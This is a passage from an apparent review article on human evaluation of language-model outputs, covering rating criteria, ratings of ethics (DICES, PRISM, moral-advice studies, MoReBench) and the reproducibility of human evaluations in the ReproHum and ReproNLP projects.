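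Examples probably help human raters more than extra adjectives do. Elangovan and colleagues describe a procedure in which workers look for ambiguous cases, label a few of them, and then rate everything else with those cases added to the instructions. Summaries A and B could serve as examples, with an explanation of why each does well on one criterion and badly on the other.

Designers can also replace a rating with a kind of rubric. Elangovan and colleagues recommend breaking a text into single facts and having raters check for each one. This would work for relevance. A list for the bridge article might contain the closure, its dates, the cracks and the new bus route. Summary B includes all four, and summary A includes none. The researchers point out that the method can't measure coherence, which depends on how the facts fit together.

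*Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* instead proposes merging the criteria into a single overall rating. When AI judges rated simplified texts, they agreed with one another more on overall quality than on meaning or simplicity. But higher agreement is weak evidence for an overall rating, because judges with the same general impression will agree even if they haven't examined each quality. A single rating would also give the two bridge summaries the same score again.

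Researchers can also find out which qualities raters can distinguish before fixing the criteria. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026), crowd workers rated translated and simplified texts on a long list of adjective pairs. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings which rise and fall together. For each type of text, they found four groups and kept one adjective pair for each. A second round of ratings on this short list correlated strongly with the results from the full list.

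That makes the raters' work easier, but factor analysis can't show whether two ratings rise together because they measure one quality or because of a halo effect. To find out, designers need texts that have one quality but lack the other, such as replies to the wrong prompt or summaries like A and B. If raters give summary A a low score for coherence, they are judging something else as well.

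## What do ratings of ethics measure?

"Ethics" is as ambiguous a criterion as "coherence". Raters may be judging whether an output breaks a stated rule, whether it could cause harm, whether a moral judgement in it is acceptable, or whether its moral reasoning is good. The loan reply advises the woman to refuse her brother kindly, to say that her savings are gone, and to lend him half if he gets upset. Raters would score it differently on each of these questions.

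| Criterion | Question for the rater | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | Does the reply break the rule "Do not advise users to deceive people"? | Yes, unless her savings really are gone |
| Harm | Could the reply hurt anyone? | Probably not seriously |
| Moral judgement | Is it acceptable to tell a brother this lie? | Raters will differ |
| Moral reasoning | Does the reply weigh what matters and give good reasons? | No, it gives no reasons |

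DeepMind made early use of the question about rules with Sparrow, a chatbot it built in 2022. Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues wrote rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person, and asked raters about each rule separately (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Raters can answer such questions without agreeing on ethics, because whoever wrote the rule has already decided what is wrong. The answers therefore measure how well replies comply with the rule writer's views. A reply that helps someone hide from a violent partner would also be marked down under a rule against deception.

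Raters judging harm predict what a reply might lead to, while raters assessing a moral judgement decide whether its view of right and wrong is acceptable. That view can be acceptable even if the reasoning behind it is poor. For example, "Don't lie to him, because he might find out" gives sound advice for a weak reason.

### DICES and the question of harm

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings than usual for *DICES Dataset* to find out whether different people see the same risks in a conversation. The dataset's two parts contain 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe or undesirable reply. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

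| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, from India and the US | 123, all from the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Raters flagged for poor work | 13 | 19 |

The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters answered yes, no or unsure, and a single yes meant that the rater's overall judgement was "unsafe". That label therefore covers both harm and rule-breaking, since a chatbot that recommends a brand of shoes may break a policy without hurting anyone. The single-yes rule also magnifies small mistakes. With 16 questions, a rater who wrongly answers yes 2% of the time would call about 28% of safe conversations unsafe, if the mistakes are independent.

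*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate people's answers, reuses the DICES-990 conversations and asks one broad question about each, whether the last reply is unsafe for any reason. In its example, someone says they are fine, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater might find that considerate, while another might worry that it discourages a person who needs help.

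In DICES-350, after the researchers had removed the 19 flagged raters, just over 60% of the overall judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Safety experts also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts saw a problem and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have noticed risks that the raters missed. But they also write the guidelines for such evaluations, so they may have applied a stricter definition of safety.

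*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed the ratings from both parts by group. With other characteristics held constant, neither ethnicity nor gender alone made a clear difference, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, whereas East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters the difference was 11 percentage points.

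These estimates are uncertain. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, and the statistical model explained 60.4% of the variation in ratings whether or not it included combinations of characteristics. The paper reports a strong effect of age but is inconsistent about its direction. The results section reports that each older generation gave about 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but the discussion describes younger raters as more likely to answer "unsafe". The researchers may also have screened out some sincere minority opinions, because they treated frequent disagreement with others as a warning sign. They did check each suspicious rater by hand.

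### PRISM and contested subjects

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) let people choose what to talk about, whereas DICES gave everyone the same conversations. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples chosen to resemble the populations of the UK and the US. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject on which people in their community disagree. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings were stored as numbers from 1 to 100, which participants never saw. The conversation then continued with the model the participant had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

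PRISM measures how much people liked replies in conversations that were often about ethics, not whether they thought the replies were ethical. Somebody who gives a reply about abortion a high score may agree with it, or may appreciate its balance or tone. The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good. They told the models to use at most 50 words so that length would matter less, but longer replies still scored higher. Replies that ended with a question also scored higher, while refusals scored lower. Together, the features of style and refusal that the researchers examined explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

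The ranking of models changed with the participants. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

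Some of these shifts may be due to chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, the scores were so noisy that support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. Choice of subject could also explain part of the regional differences, since people in the US asked about abortion more often than people elsewhere. But it can't explain all the differences, because participants still rated replies differently when they had asked almost the same question. One group of such similar questions, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious people.

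Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group picked one model for everybody. In the US sample, all-male groups picked models that suited the whole population less well than those picked by representative groups. Groups of 100 White participants picked models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-White participants less well.

The researchers also found that no model satisfied a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model was people's first choice 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Four equally good models would each win 25% of the time, so people were less divided than 45% makes it sound. The same model could also still win a majority of votes against any single rival.

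### What six out of ten can hide

Suppose ten people, five from each of two countries, judge whether the loan reply is acceptable. All five from country A accept it, but four of the five from country B object to the lie.

| Way of reporting | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acceptable |
| Mean, counting yes as 1 and no as 0 | 0.6 |
| Report by group | Country A: 5 of 5 accept; country B: 1 of 5 accepts |

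The majority vote leaves out the objections. The mean shows that some people objected, but it would also be 0.6 if three people in each country had accepted the reply. A developer can see from the report by group that the reply may be a problem in country B.

The overall result also depends on how many raters come from each country. If these raters are typical and a share b of the model's users live in country B, the share of users who accept the reply is

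(1 − b) × 1 + b × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8b.

The share of users who approve of the reply is 92% if a tenth of them live in country B and 36% if four fifths do. Most users disapprove if more than 62.5% live in country B. The designers partly decided the result when they recruited five raters from each country.

Reporting ratings by group requires far more than ten raters, though. If nationality made no difference and any six of the ten were equally likely to accept the reply, all the raters from one country would still accept it about 5% of the time (10 of 210 possible arrangements). If the designers also split the same raters by age, gender and education, the chance of at least one group accepting it unanimously rises to about 18%, assuming the splits are even and independent. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing the groups before they see the ratings.

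### Moral advice and persuasive writing

Models have done well when people compared their moral advice with humans' advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) ran two such studies. In one, as The Decoder reports, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's on almost every quality, including moral correctness, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

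The raters may have been responding to the writing. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes Christian Terwiesch, who ran a similar study, as saying that a persuasive adviser can also convince people that the advice is ethically good. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates without knowing which was which, and favoured GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to style.

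Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to reduce differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They then asked three groups whether GPT-4's advice or Appiah's was more useful on 20 dilemmas from the column. People recruited online chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%, and MBA students 51.3%. Only the first result was statistically significant. The three groups appear to differ less than the groups in DICES and PRISM, but the study could have missed a large difference between experts and the public. The expert panel had only 11 members, and their true preference for GPT-4's advice could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 75%.

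In a second experiment with 642 people, participants chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when they didn't know who had written it and 46.8% when they did. The texts were identical, so the difference of about seven percentage points reflects attitudes to the author. Hiding the source removes that influence but not the influence of good writing, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that participants judged the advice and its presentation together. They also asked participants about usefulness rather than ethics, and the woman may find a lie to tell her brother very useful even if telling it is unethical.

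An editor could write each piece of advice in both a plain and a polished version to separate the ethics of the advice from the quality of the writing. If raters preferred the polished version whatever it recommended, their ratings would mostly measure writing quality.

### Rating the reasoning

More specific questions can also help. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral reasoning into five tasks and asked 590 people to compare answers from six models and from non-experts. For each pair, the raters chose the answer that was better at

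- identifying the morally important features of the situation,
- weighing their importance,
- explaining why they matter,
- combining the reasons into a clear conclusion, and
- identifying what else one would need to know.

In the first experiment, which used 12 published scenarios, every model did at least as well as the human answers on all five tasks. The largest lead, GPT-4o's in identifying important features, was small, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with a human answer. The researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers for each scenario.

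Raters did not always favor the same eloquent model. GPT-4o did significantly better than the human answers on four tasks, but only Llama 3.3 did so on reaching clear conclusions. The second experiment is stronger evidence that raters were not just rewarding eloquence. Its new scenarios mixed the important features with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, even though they presumably wrote just as fluently as before.

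That reversal also suggests that ordinary test scenarios make models look better than they are, because whoever writes a short dilemma has already selected the relevant facts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models and found that almost all used scenarios prepared in this way. Only three tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information.

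*MoReBench* (2025) assesses reasoning with rubrics instead of comparisons. Its developers recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential, and an AI judge scores the answers. Two experts who checked a sample by hand agreed well on whether answers met the criteria, with a kappa of 0.75. So people who disagree about whether a reply is ethical can still agree on whether it considers the brother's feelings. But the rubric's writers have already decided that it should, and 74% of them were men and 55% lived in the US.

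The developers tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 scenarios, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. These similar scores suggest little overall bias, although individual rubrics could still favour different sides.

Checking for specific points reduces the influence of charm on the score, but it favors longer responses. *MoReBench* mainly scores the reasoning that a model produces before its final answer, and longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. It compared models of different sizes within five families, and the smallest model scored highest in three of them. With scores adjusted for length, the largest model scored highest in four.

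On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other (these figures come from the paper's table of results; its text gives lower averages). The gap may exaggerate the difference in ability, because even a blank answer satisfies a criterion that only requires avoiding something.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that existing tests can't establish moral competence. According to the university's news site (UAB Reporter, 2026), they distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Good advice alone doesn't show competence, since the model may have seen similar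 dilemmas and their answers in its training data.

May and his co-authors therefore want new dilemmas, each presented in several wordings and formats, with some details changed. The advice should change when a relevant detail does, but not otherwise. The loan advice might reasonably change if the brother needs the money for an operation, but not if the woman asks on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Persuasive writing matters less in such a test because the test measures how the advice changes between versions. People still have to decide which details are relevant, and the researchers expect the answer to vary between cultures. They suggest this may require an international effort to develop culturally specific tests. Their paper is a plan for evaluations, so no results yet show how well it works.

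### Whose judgement should count

The best argument for experts is that moral questions need careful thought, and experts have more time and training to notice a hidden assumption or consequence that a quick reader would miss. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it would be wrongheaded to treat the average view of crowd workers "casually evaluating a situation" as more reliable than Appiah's. In DICES, experts flagged many conversations that the majority of raters had passed, which is compatible with this argument.

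The main difficulty is that experts disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give medical advice from an ethicist's judgements. The program needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. The choice of ethicist therefore determined the ethics it learned. *Limitations of Computational Morality* raises a more basic doubt, that claims about artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible.

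The case for having the public rate ethics rests on legitimacy. A widely used model affects millions of people who never agreed to let a few philosophers or company employees decide what it may say. A large and varied sample also makes it less likely that one group's assumptions will be mistaken for universal ones. But a public vote can overrule a minority on the questions that matter most to it, and Kirk and colleagues point out that people sometimes prefer things that are bad for themselves or others.

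People affected by an output may recognise an insult or a risk that others miss, and they also bear more of the harm. But they have interests of their own and may disagree with one another. In the loan example, the woman, her brother and anyone who depends on her income are all affected, and the brother is unlikely to be impartial about whether she should refuse.

The choice of raters depends partly on the question. Trained raters can check whether a reply breaks a stated rule. Judging whether medical advice is dangerous takes a clinician, while people who have experienced a type of abuse may be better at recognising it. No group has such a clear advantage in deciding whether a moral judgement is acceptable, so designers have more reason to ask several groups and report their ratings separately.

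### Whether agreement shows correctness

Even if designers could settle who should judge, the raters could agree and still be wrong. Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgement with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. Raters can also share a moral mistake, as large majorities in many past societies did when they accepted slavery.

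Agreement can still be evidence. When raters with different values and interests independently condemn a reply, a fault in the reply is often a better explanation than a shared prejudice. This argument is weaker when the raters come from similar backgrounds or all respond to the same persuasive style.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that, outside extreme cases, evaluations should stop treating people's moral judgements as a correct answer. They found that 75% of the papers they surveyed compared models with some reference standard, often the judgements of crowd workers or experts. Like the perspectivists, they point out that reasonable people can disagree, and they add that combining people's judgements can produce a position that makes no sense. Suppose three raters consider the loan reply:

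| | Does it advise a lie? | Is such a lie wrong? | Is the reply unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent. Rater 3, for example, assumes that the woman's savings really are gone. Yet most raters judge that the reply advises a lie, most judge that the lie is wrong, and most judge that the reply is acceptable.

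Snoswell and colleagues would ask instead whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model keeps its judgements within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Two models could then give the woman opposite advice and both do well. The choice of raters would still matter, because somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends. But people who disagree about whether she should lend the money may more easily agree that threatening her brother would be wrong.

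## Does a human evaluation give the same result when it is repeated?

Inter-rater agreement compares the ratings of people in the same evaluation. It doesn't show whether the result is reproducible, meaning that a different group of raters would reach it too. Testing this requires running the evaluation again, which language technology researchers have rarely done. The main exception is ReproHum, a project based in Aberdeen and Dublin whose partner labs repeated published evaluations.

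### The search for evaluations to repeat

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, found 177 papers containing the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants" in a leading conference and a leading journal from 2018 to 2022. They excluded papers that reported no new evaluation, and a few whose evaluation needed specialists such as doctors or would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to raters. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 came with enough published information for another team to repeat the evaluation.

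The researchers then emailed the authors about all 116 papers. They received replies for 39% of the papers and enough information to continue for 20. Many authors who replied could not help. The most common reason was that they had left the university where they did the work, usually as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files. After further rounds of questions, the researchers had full details of experiments from 15 papers (13%).

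To check the 5% figure, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, drew 20 papers at random from a larger set of 631. One of the 20 (again 5%) had made public both the outputs that raters saw and the form they filled in. With such a small sample, the true share could easily be 10% or more, but it is clearly low. Researchers have since adopted frameworks for reporting evaluations, but according to Mei and colleagues these have not fully solved the problem.

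ReproHum selected six of the well-documented experiments and found flaws in five of them. They included

- wrong figures in the published paper, which made systems look better or worse than they were,
- a number of items that didn't match the authors' files,
- items in a fixed order that the authors believed they had randomised,
- very unequal workloads for raters who, according to the paper, had all done the same amount,
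- improvised attention checks for only some of the raters, with the earlier work of those who failed still counted, and
- a preference for one rater's scores over an average.

Belz and Thomson (2023), in *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe a case of the last flaw. Three raters scored the same ten summaries of customer service conversations, but the original researchers kept only the scores of the "most experienced" one. The teams that repeated the evaluation could not find out what kind of experience this meant, and the order of the systems changed depending on which rater's scores they used.

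An exact repeat of a flawed experiment mostly shows whether the flaw has the same effect twice. The project therefore decided to correct and standardise the experiments before having two labs repeat each one. The labs worked separately, sent their questions to a coordinator instead of the original authors, and recorded the design in a standard datasheet called HEDS. From 2024, the project stopped trying to copy every detail, because small differences should not change the result of a sound evaluation.

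All the evaluations that reached this stage came from researchers who had kept their files and answered their email. These researchers may also run more careful evaluations than average, in which case the results make the field look better than it is.

### Measuring the gap between two runs

The labs reported their repeats at an annual event called ReproNLP. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) brings together 26 experiments from the 2023 to 2025 events. Each experiment covers one criterion on one set of texts and compares the original run with one or two repeats.

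Scores from a five-point scale and a 100-point slider aren't directly comparable, so the researchers use a measure called CV*, a version of the coefficient of variation. It expresses the spread between runs as a percentage of their mean. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, gives the formula

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m,

where n is the number of runs and m the mean of their scores. The spread, s*, is the standard deviation with a correction for small samples, which would otherwise make runs look too similar. With only two runs, the formula reduces to almost exactly

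CV* = 100 × difference / mean.

Yao and colleagues (2022) built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five raters scored the readability of its output from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.71. When the evaluation was repeated, five new raters gave the same texts an average of 3.85. CV* requires a scale that starts at 0, so the scores become 3.71 and 2.85. Their difference is 0.86 and their mean is 3.28, so CV* is about 100 × 0.86 / 3.28, or 26.2. The full formula gives 26.14. Without the shift it would give 20.0, and the evaluation would look more reproducible only because its lowest score was called 1 instead of 0.

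Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. These bands reflect the values found in earlier repeats and don't show how large a difference would matter to somebody choosing a model.

The measure comes from metrology, the science of measurement, which treats reproducibility as a property of measurements made under stated conditions. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, gives the example of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum that was weighed seven times, with results between 87.2 and 92 grams. Most of that spread probably comes from a 1991 treatment that removed dirt and corrosion, and different scales may account for some of the rest. The spread would be hard to interpret without that history. In a human evaluation, the conditions include the raters, their instructions and the form they fill in. Two runs give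 only a rough estimate of the spread, since two scores can be close by luck.

CV* works poorly when scores are near zero, because it divides by the mean. In one experiment, two raters checked computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. For one system, both raters found an error in 16% of definitions in the original run and 57% in the repeat, which gives a CV* of 112. If the researchers had used the same judgements to report the share of definitions that passed, the scores would have been 84% and 43%, and CV* would have been 64.

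### When the order of systems survives

The raters who repeated the readability evaluation gave lower scores to all three sets of questions. Scores fell from 4.95 to 4.38 for questions written by people, from 4.71 to 3.85 for those from Yao and colleagues' system, and from 4.08 to 3.14 for those from an older system. The order stayed the same, so a ranking can be reproduced even when the scores are not. Three systems would keep their order by chance one time in six, but in an evaluation of the fluency of scientific definitions, all three runs also ranked three systems in the same order, although the scores varied between runs (mean CV* 26.87).

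A developer who required an average readability of 4 would have accepted Yao and colleagues' system after the original run and rejected it after the repeat. Comparing a new system with a published score is also risky. If the second group of raters had given a new system 4.2, it would have looked worse than the older system's published 4.71, even though the same raters gave the older system only 3.85. Having the same raters judge both systems is safer.

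To measure how well a ranking is reproduced, the researchers count the pairs of systems that have the same order in both runs. The table shows this count for six of the experiments. CV* is averaged over all the systems in an experiment.

| What raters judged | Form of judgement | Raters in each run | CV* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | Best-worst choice | 7 and 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
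| Social acceptability of texts about news headlines | Yes or no | Unknown and 42 | 10.46 | 2 of 3 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | Choice between two | 206, 262 and unknown | 21.12 | 9 of 10 in one repeat, 5 of 10 in the other |
| Readability of questions and answers | 1 to 5 scale | 5 and 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Preservation of meaning in rewritten sentences | 0 to 100 slider | 6 and 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
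| Factual truth of definitions | Yes or no | 2 and 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

The scores for the summaries from Bai and colleagues (2021) had the lowest CV* of the 26 experiments. On a scale from −1 to 1, no system's best-worst score changed by more than about 0.02 between the two runs.

An evaluation of rewritten sentences gave very different results when it was repeated. Reif and colleagues (2022) had systems make sentences more positive, and asked raters how much of the original meaning remained apart from that change. When Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) repeated the evaluation in *ReproHum #0669-08*, scores were about 21 points lower on average. The best system in the original run, which had been told only to paraphrase the sentence, fell from 90 points to 46 and became the worst. Among the other five systems, 6 of 10 pairs kept their order. Four of those five had originally scored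 within 1.5 points of one another, so chance alone could have changed their order.

One important difference between the two runs was the raters. The original raters were professionals who had first practised on ten examples and asked questions about the instructions. Onderková and colleagues had no access to those raters and used crowd workers, without a practice session. The crowd workers hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10), which suggests they understood the task differently. Some may have marked down the plain paraphrases for not being more positive, although the instructions asked only about meaning. Onderková and colleagues also suggest that people have come to expect more of AI since the original run in 2021. Their study can't separate these explanations, and the original paper did not report how well its own raters agreed.

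In the coherence experiment, the mean CV* hid a serious disagreement between runs. Crowd workers compared reports of basketball games from five sources: a person, a program that fills in templates, and three neural networks. The mean CV* was 21.12, which falls in the medium band. But the template program came last in the original run and in one repeat, and first in the other repeat. Its CV* was 57, while two of the neural networks had values below 6.

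Social acceptability is the closest that these experiments come to a judgement of ethics. Its CV* of 10.46 looks encouraging. Overall quality did much worse in the same study, with a mean CV* of 44.83, and the repeat reversed the order of all three systems on that criterion. But a yes-or-no question about texts on news headlines is a narrow test, and the result can't be extended to moral dilemmas on which raters are known to disagree.

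No experiment in the collection combined a very low CV* with a badly scrambled ranking, but a low CV* can accompany smaller changes in ranking when systems score close together. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) describes an experiment in which sixty people rated the clarity of texts from six sources on a seven-point scale, and all six averages lay between 4.90 and 5.42. The repeat had a CV* of only 3.44, yet 3 of the 15 pairs of sources changed order. This case is more relevant to leading chatbots because they are now so close on public rankings.

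### What went with better reproducibility

Belz and colleagues looked for design features that the more reproducible experiments shared, and one was the number of raters. All but one of the experiments with seven or more raters had a CV* below 23, and the exception asked people to count facts. A larger group is less likely to consist mostly of unusually strict or lenient people. Small groups can also give reproducible results. An experiment in which three raters judged whether summaries of customer service conversations were repetitive had a CV* of 2.83.

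Another feature was a small number of possible answers. In the researchers' own table, 7 of the 17 experiments that offered raters at most three answers had a CV* below 11, compared with 2 of the 9 that offered more (the paper's text counts eight experiments below 11 instead of nine). The difference is in the expected direction but isn't large.

People can use the same answer options differently even when there are only a few. In one evaluation of fluency, raters compared two texts and could call them equal. They chose "equal" in 33% to 40% of comparisons in the original run, depending on the systems, but in only 19% to 23% when Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser repeated the evaluation in *ReproHum #0927-03*. With fewer ties, the most common answer changed for two of the four pairs of systems, and Dinkar and colleagues concluded that they could not reproduce the original results.

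Simple tasks also gave more repeatable results than demanding ones. Checking the truth of a scientific definition, for which raters could search the internet, had a CV* of 58.71. The two worst results came from counting tasks, with 84.78 for facts that contradicted the data and 149.72 for redundant passages. These values are high partly because of the problem with scores near zero. In the basketball reports written by people, raters found an average of 0.07 contradicted facts in the original run and 1.53 and 0.66 in the repeats. But raters in the repeats did find far more errors, and people often disagree about what counts as a fact in a sports report.

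Relative judgement had a lower mean CV* than direct rating, at 16.35 compared with 23.06. This advantage is fragile because it is based on 11 experiments with relative judgement and 10 with direct rating. The median was higher for relative judgement (20.48) than for direct rating (18.16), and without its two worst experiments, direct rating would have a mean of 14.55.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect lower values from some relative methods. Best-worst scores always average zero across the systems, because raters pick a worst text whenever they pick a best one. In the readability evaluation, stricter raters lowered all the scores at once, which can't happen with best-worst scores. This makes runs easier to compare, but it doesn't mean raters in the two runs had similar standards.

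Even a clear pattern in these 26 experiments would not establish a cause, because the features occur together. Three experiments asked how well a text preserved meaning. Two used choices between pairs and had a CV* of 4.11 and 6.15, while the third, with the rewritten sentences, used a slider and had 29.86. Relative judgement could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the experiments. In the repeats of the first two, well over 100 people chose between two answers, while the third had six raters and a 100-point scale. The first two also came from the same research group.

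The experiments aren't independent either. They come from 18 papers, and the one on basketball reports supplied five of the experiments. Some have two runs and some three, which makes their CV* values hard to compare. One value depends on Belz and Thomson's guess that somebody mixed up the labels of two systems in an evaluation of synthetic speech. Without that correction, the two repeats fit the original poorly, with a CV* of 41.08. The collection uses the corrected value of 14.55. The researchers also examined many features after seeing the results, and with so few experiments some will correlate with good results by chance.

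To test cause and effect, researchers would change one feature at a time. For example, they could give the same texts and question to randomly assigned groups of five or fifty raters, and run each version several times. ReproHum planned a controlled study that balanced the number of raters, their training and the difficulty of the task, but it found too few usable experiments. Its main funding ended in May 2024, and the organisers expected ReproNLP 2025 to be the last event in the series. Until somebody runs such a study, using more raters is the best supported of these recommendations, because statistical theory supports it independently.

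### AI models as a check on conflicting repeats

When two repeats contradict each other, as they did on the coherence of the basketball reports, the scores alone don't show which one is unusual. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, used AI models as additional raters in three such cases. They formed groups of as many models as there had been human raters per item, gave them nearly the same instructions as the humans, and combined their answers in the same way.

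On coherence, the scores from two groups of models correlated at 0.98 and 0.96 with the original run, and at 0.98 and 0.99 with the repeat that had confirmed it. Their correlations with the other repeat were −0.55 and −0.63. In the other two cases, the models' scores were also close to the original and one repeat but not to the other. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the run that differs is probably less reliable. They recommend this check only if different models agree strongly with one another and with one of the conflicting runs, and disagree strongly with the other.

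The correlations may also suggest what went wrong. If a run's scores are unrelated to those from the other runs, an error in the code may have matched the scores to the wrong items. A negative correlation could mean that a bug reversed the signs. Reversing the signs of the anomalous run's coherence scores puts the template program last, as in the other two runs. But it also moves a system that came fourth in both of those runs to first place, so a reversed sign can't be the whole explanation. The run may simply have had unusual raters.

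Belz and colleagues applied the check to three more conflicts in 2025, with mixed results. When judging whether definitions were factually true, the original raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, and the new raters in 57%, 51% and 54%. The models' figures were 25%, 35% and 85%, which supports the original order. In a comparison of two summarisation systems, the models' ranking matched the original and one of two repeats, but this is weak evidence because two systems can be ranked in only two ways. The result for the rewritten sentences was unclear, because the models' ranking agreed with the original on 10 of 15 pairs and with the repeat on 9.

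The check has limits even when its result is clear. Huidrom and Belz (2025) acknowledge in *Ask Me Like I'm Human* that how closely AI judges match people varies between tasks and is hard to predict. Models trained on similar text may also share preferences. The twelve groups in the first study were different combinations of only eight models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent judges. If the models and the original raters all overrated outputs with a confident tone, for example, that shared bias would make their scores agree.

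Belz and colleagues stress that a run can differ from the others even if the team did everything right. On a question of ethics, the raters in that run may hold different values.

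## What should be documented, and what do published evaluations leave out?

If researchers publish all of a chatbot's replies with a mean coherence rating of 3.9 out of 5, nobody can recompute that rating from the replies alone, because it also depends on the raters and their instructions. The 3.9 might come from three colleagues of the researchers who judged whether the sentences fit together, or from 200 crowd workers who judged whether the text "makes sense". In SummEval, experts and crowd workers scored the same summaries very differently, so readers need to know which group produced a rating.

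The documentation therefore has to describe who the raters were, what question they answered, what they saw while answering it, and how the researchers combined the answers. Readers need this information both to understand the result and to repeat the evaluation. Two audits from June 2026 measured how often published papers include these details.

### What the audits found

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from five major conferences on language technology, published from 2023 to 2025. They used keywords and a vote among three language models to narrow these to 1,891 that seemed to study longer generated texts and use human evaluation. Five people then read a sample of 356 papers from 2024 and 2025, confirmed that 284 qualified, and checked each of those 284 for 20 details. They gave credit for any information, even if it was too brief to be useful. If a paper described several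 human evaluations, they checked only the first.

| Group | Details, with the share of papers that included them |
|---|---|
| What people judged | Criteria (98%), reasons for choosing them (52%), instructions to raters (52%), earlier work that supports the choice (26%) |
| How they judged it | Number of items (85%), number of raters (77%), recruitment platform (35%), payment (29%), rating form or its code (28%), steps to ensure quality (22%), conditions for taking part (14%), ethics review (11%), power analysis (0%) |
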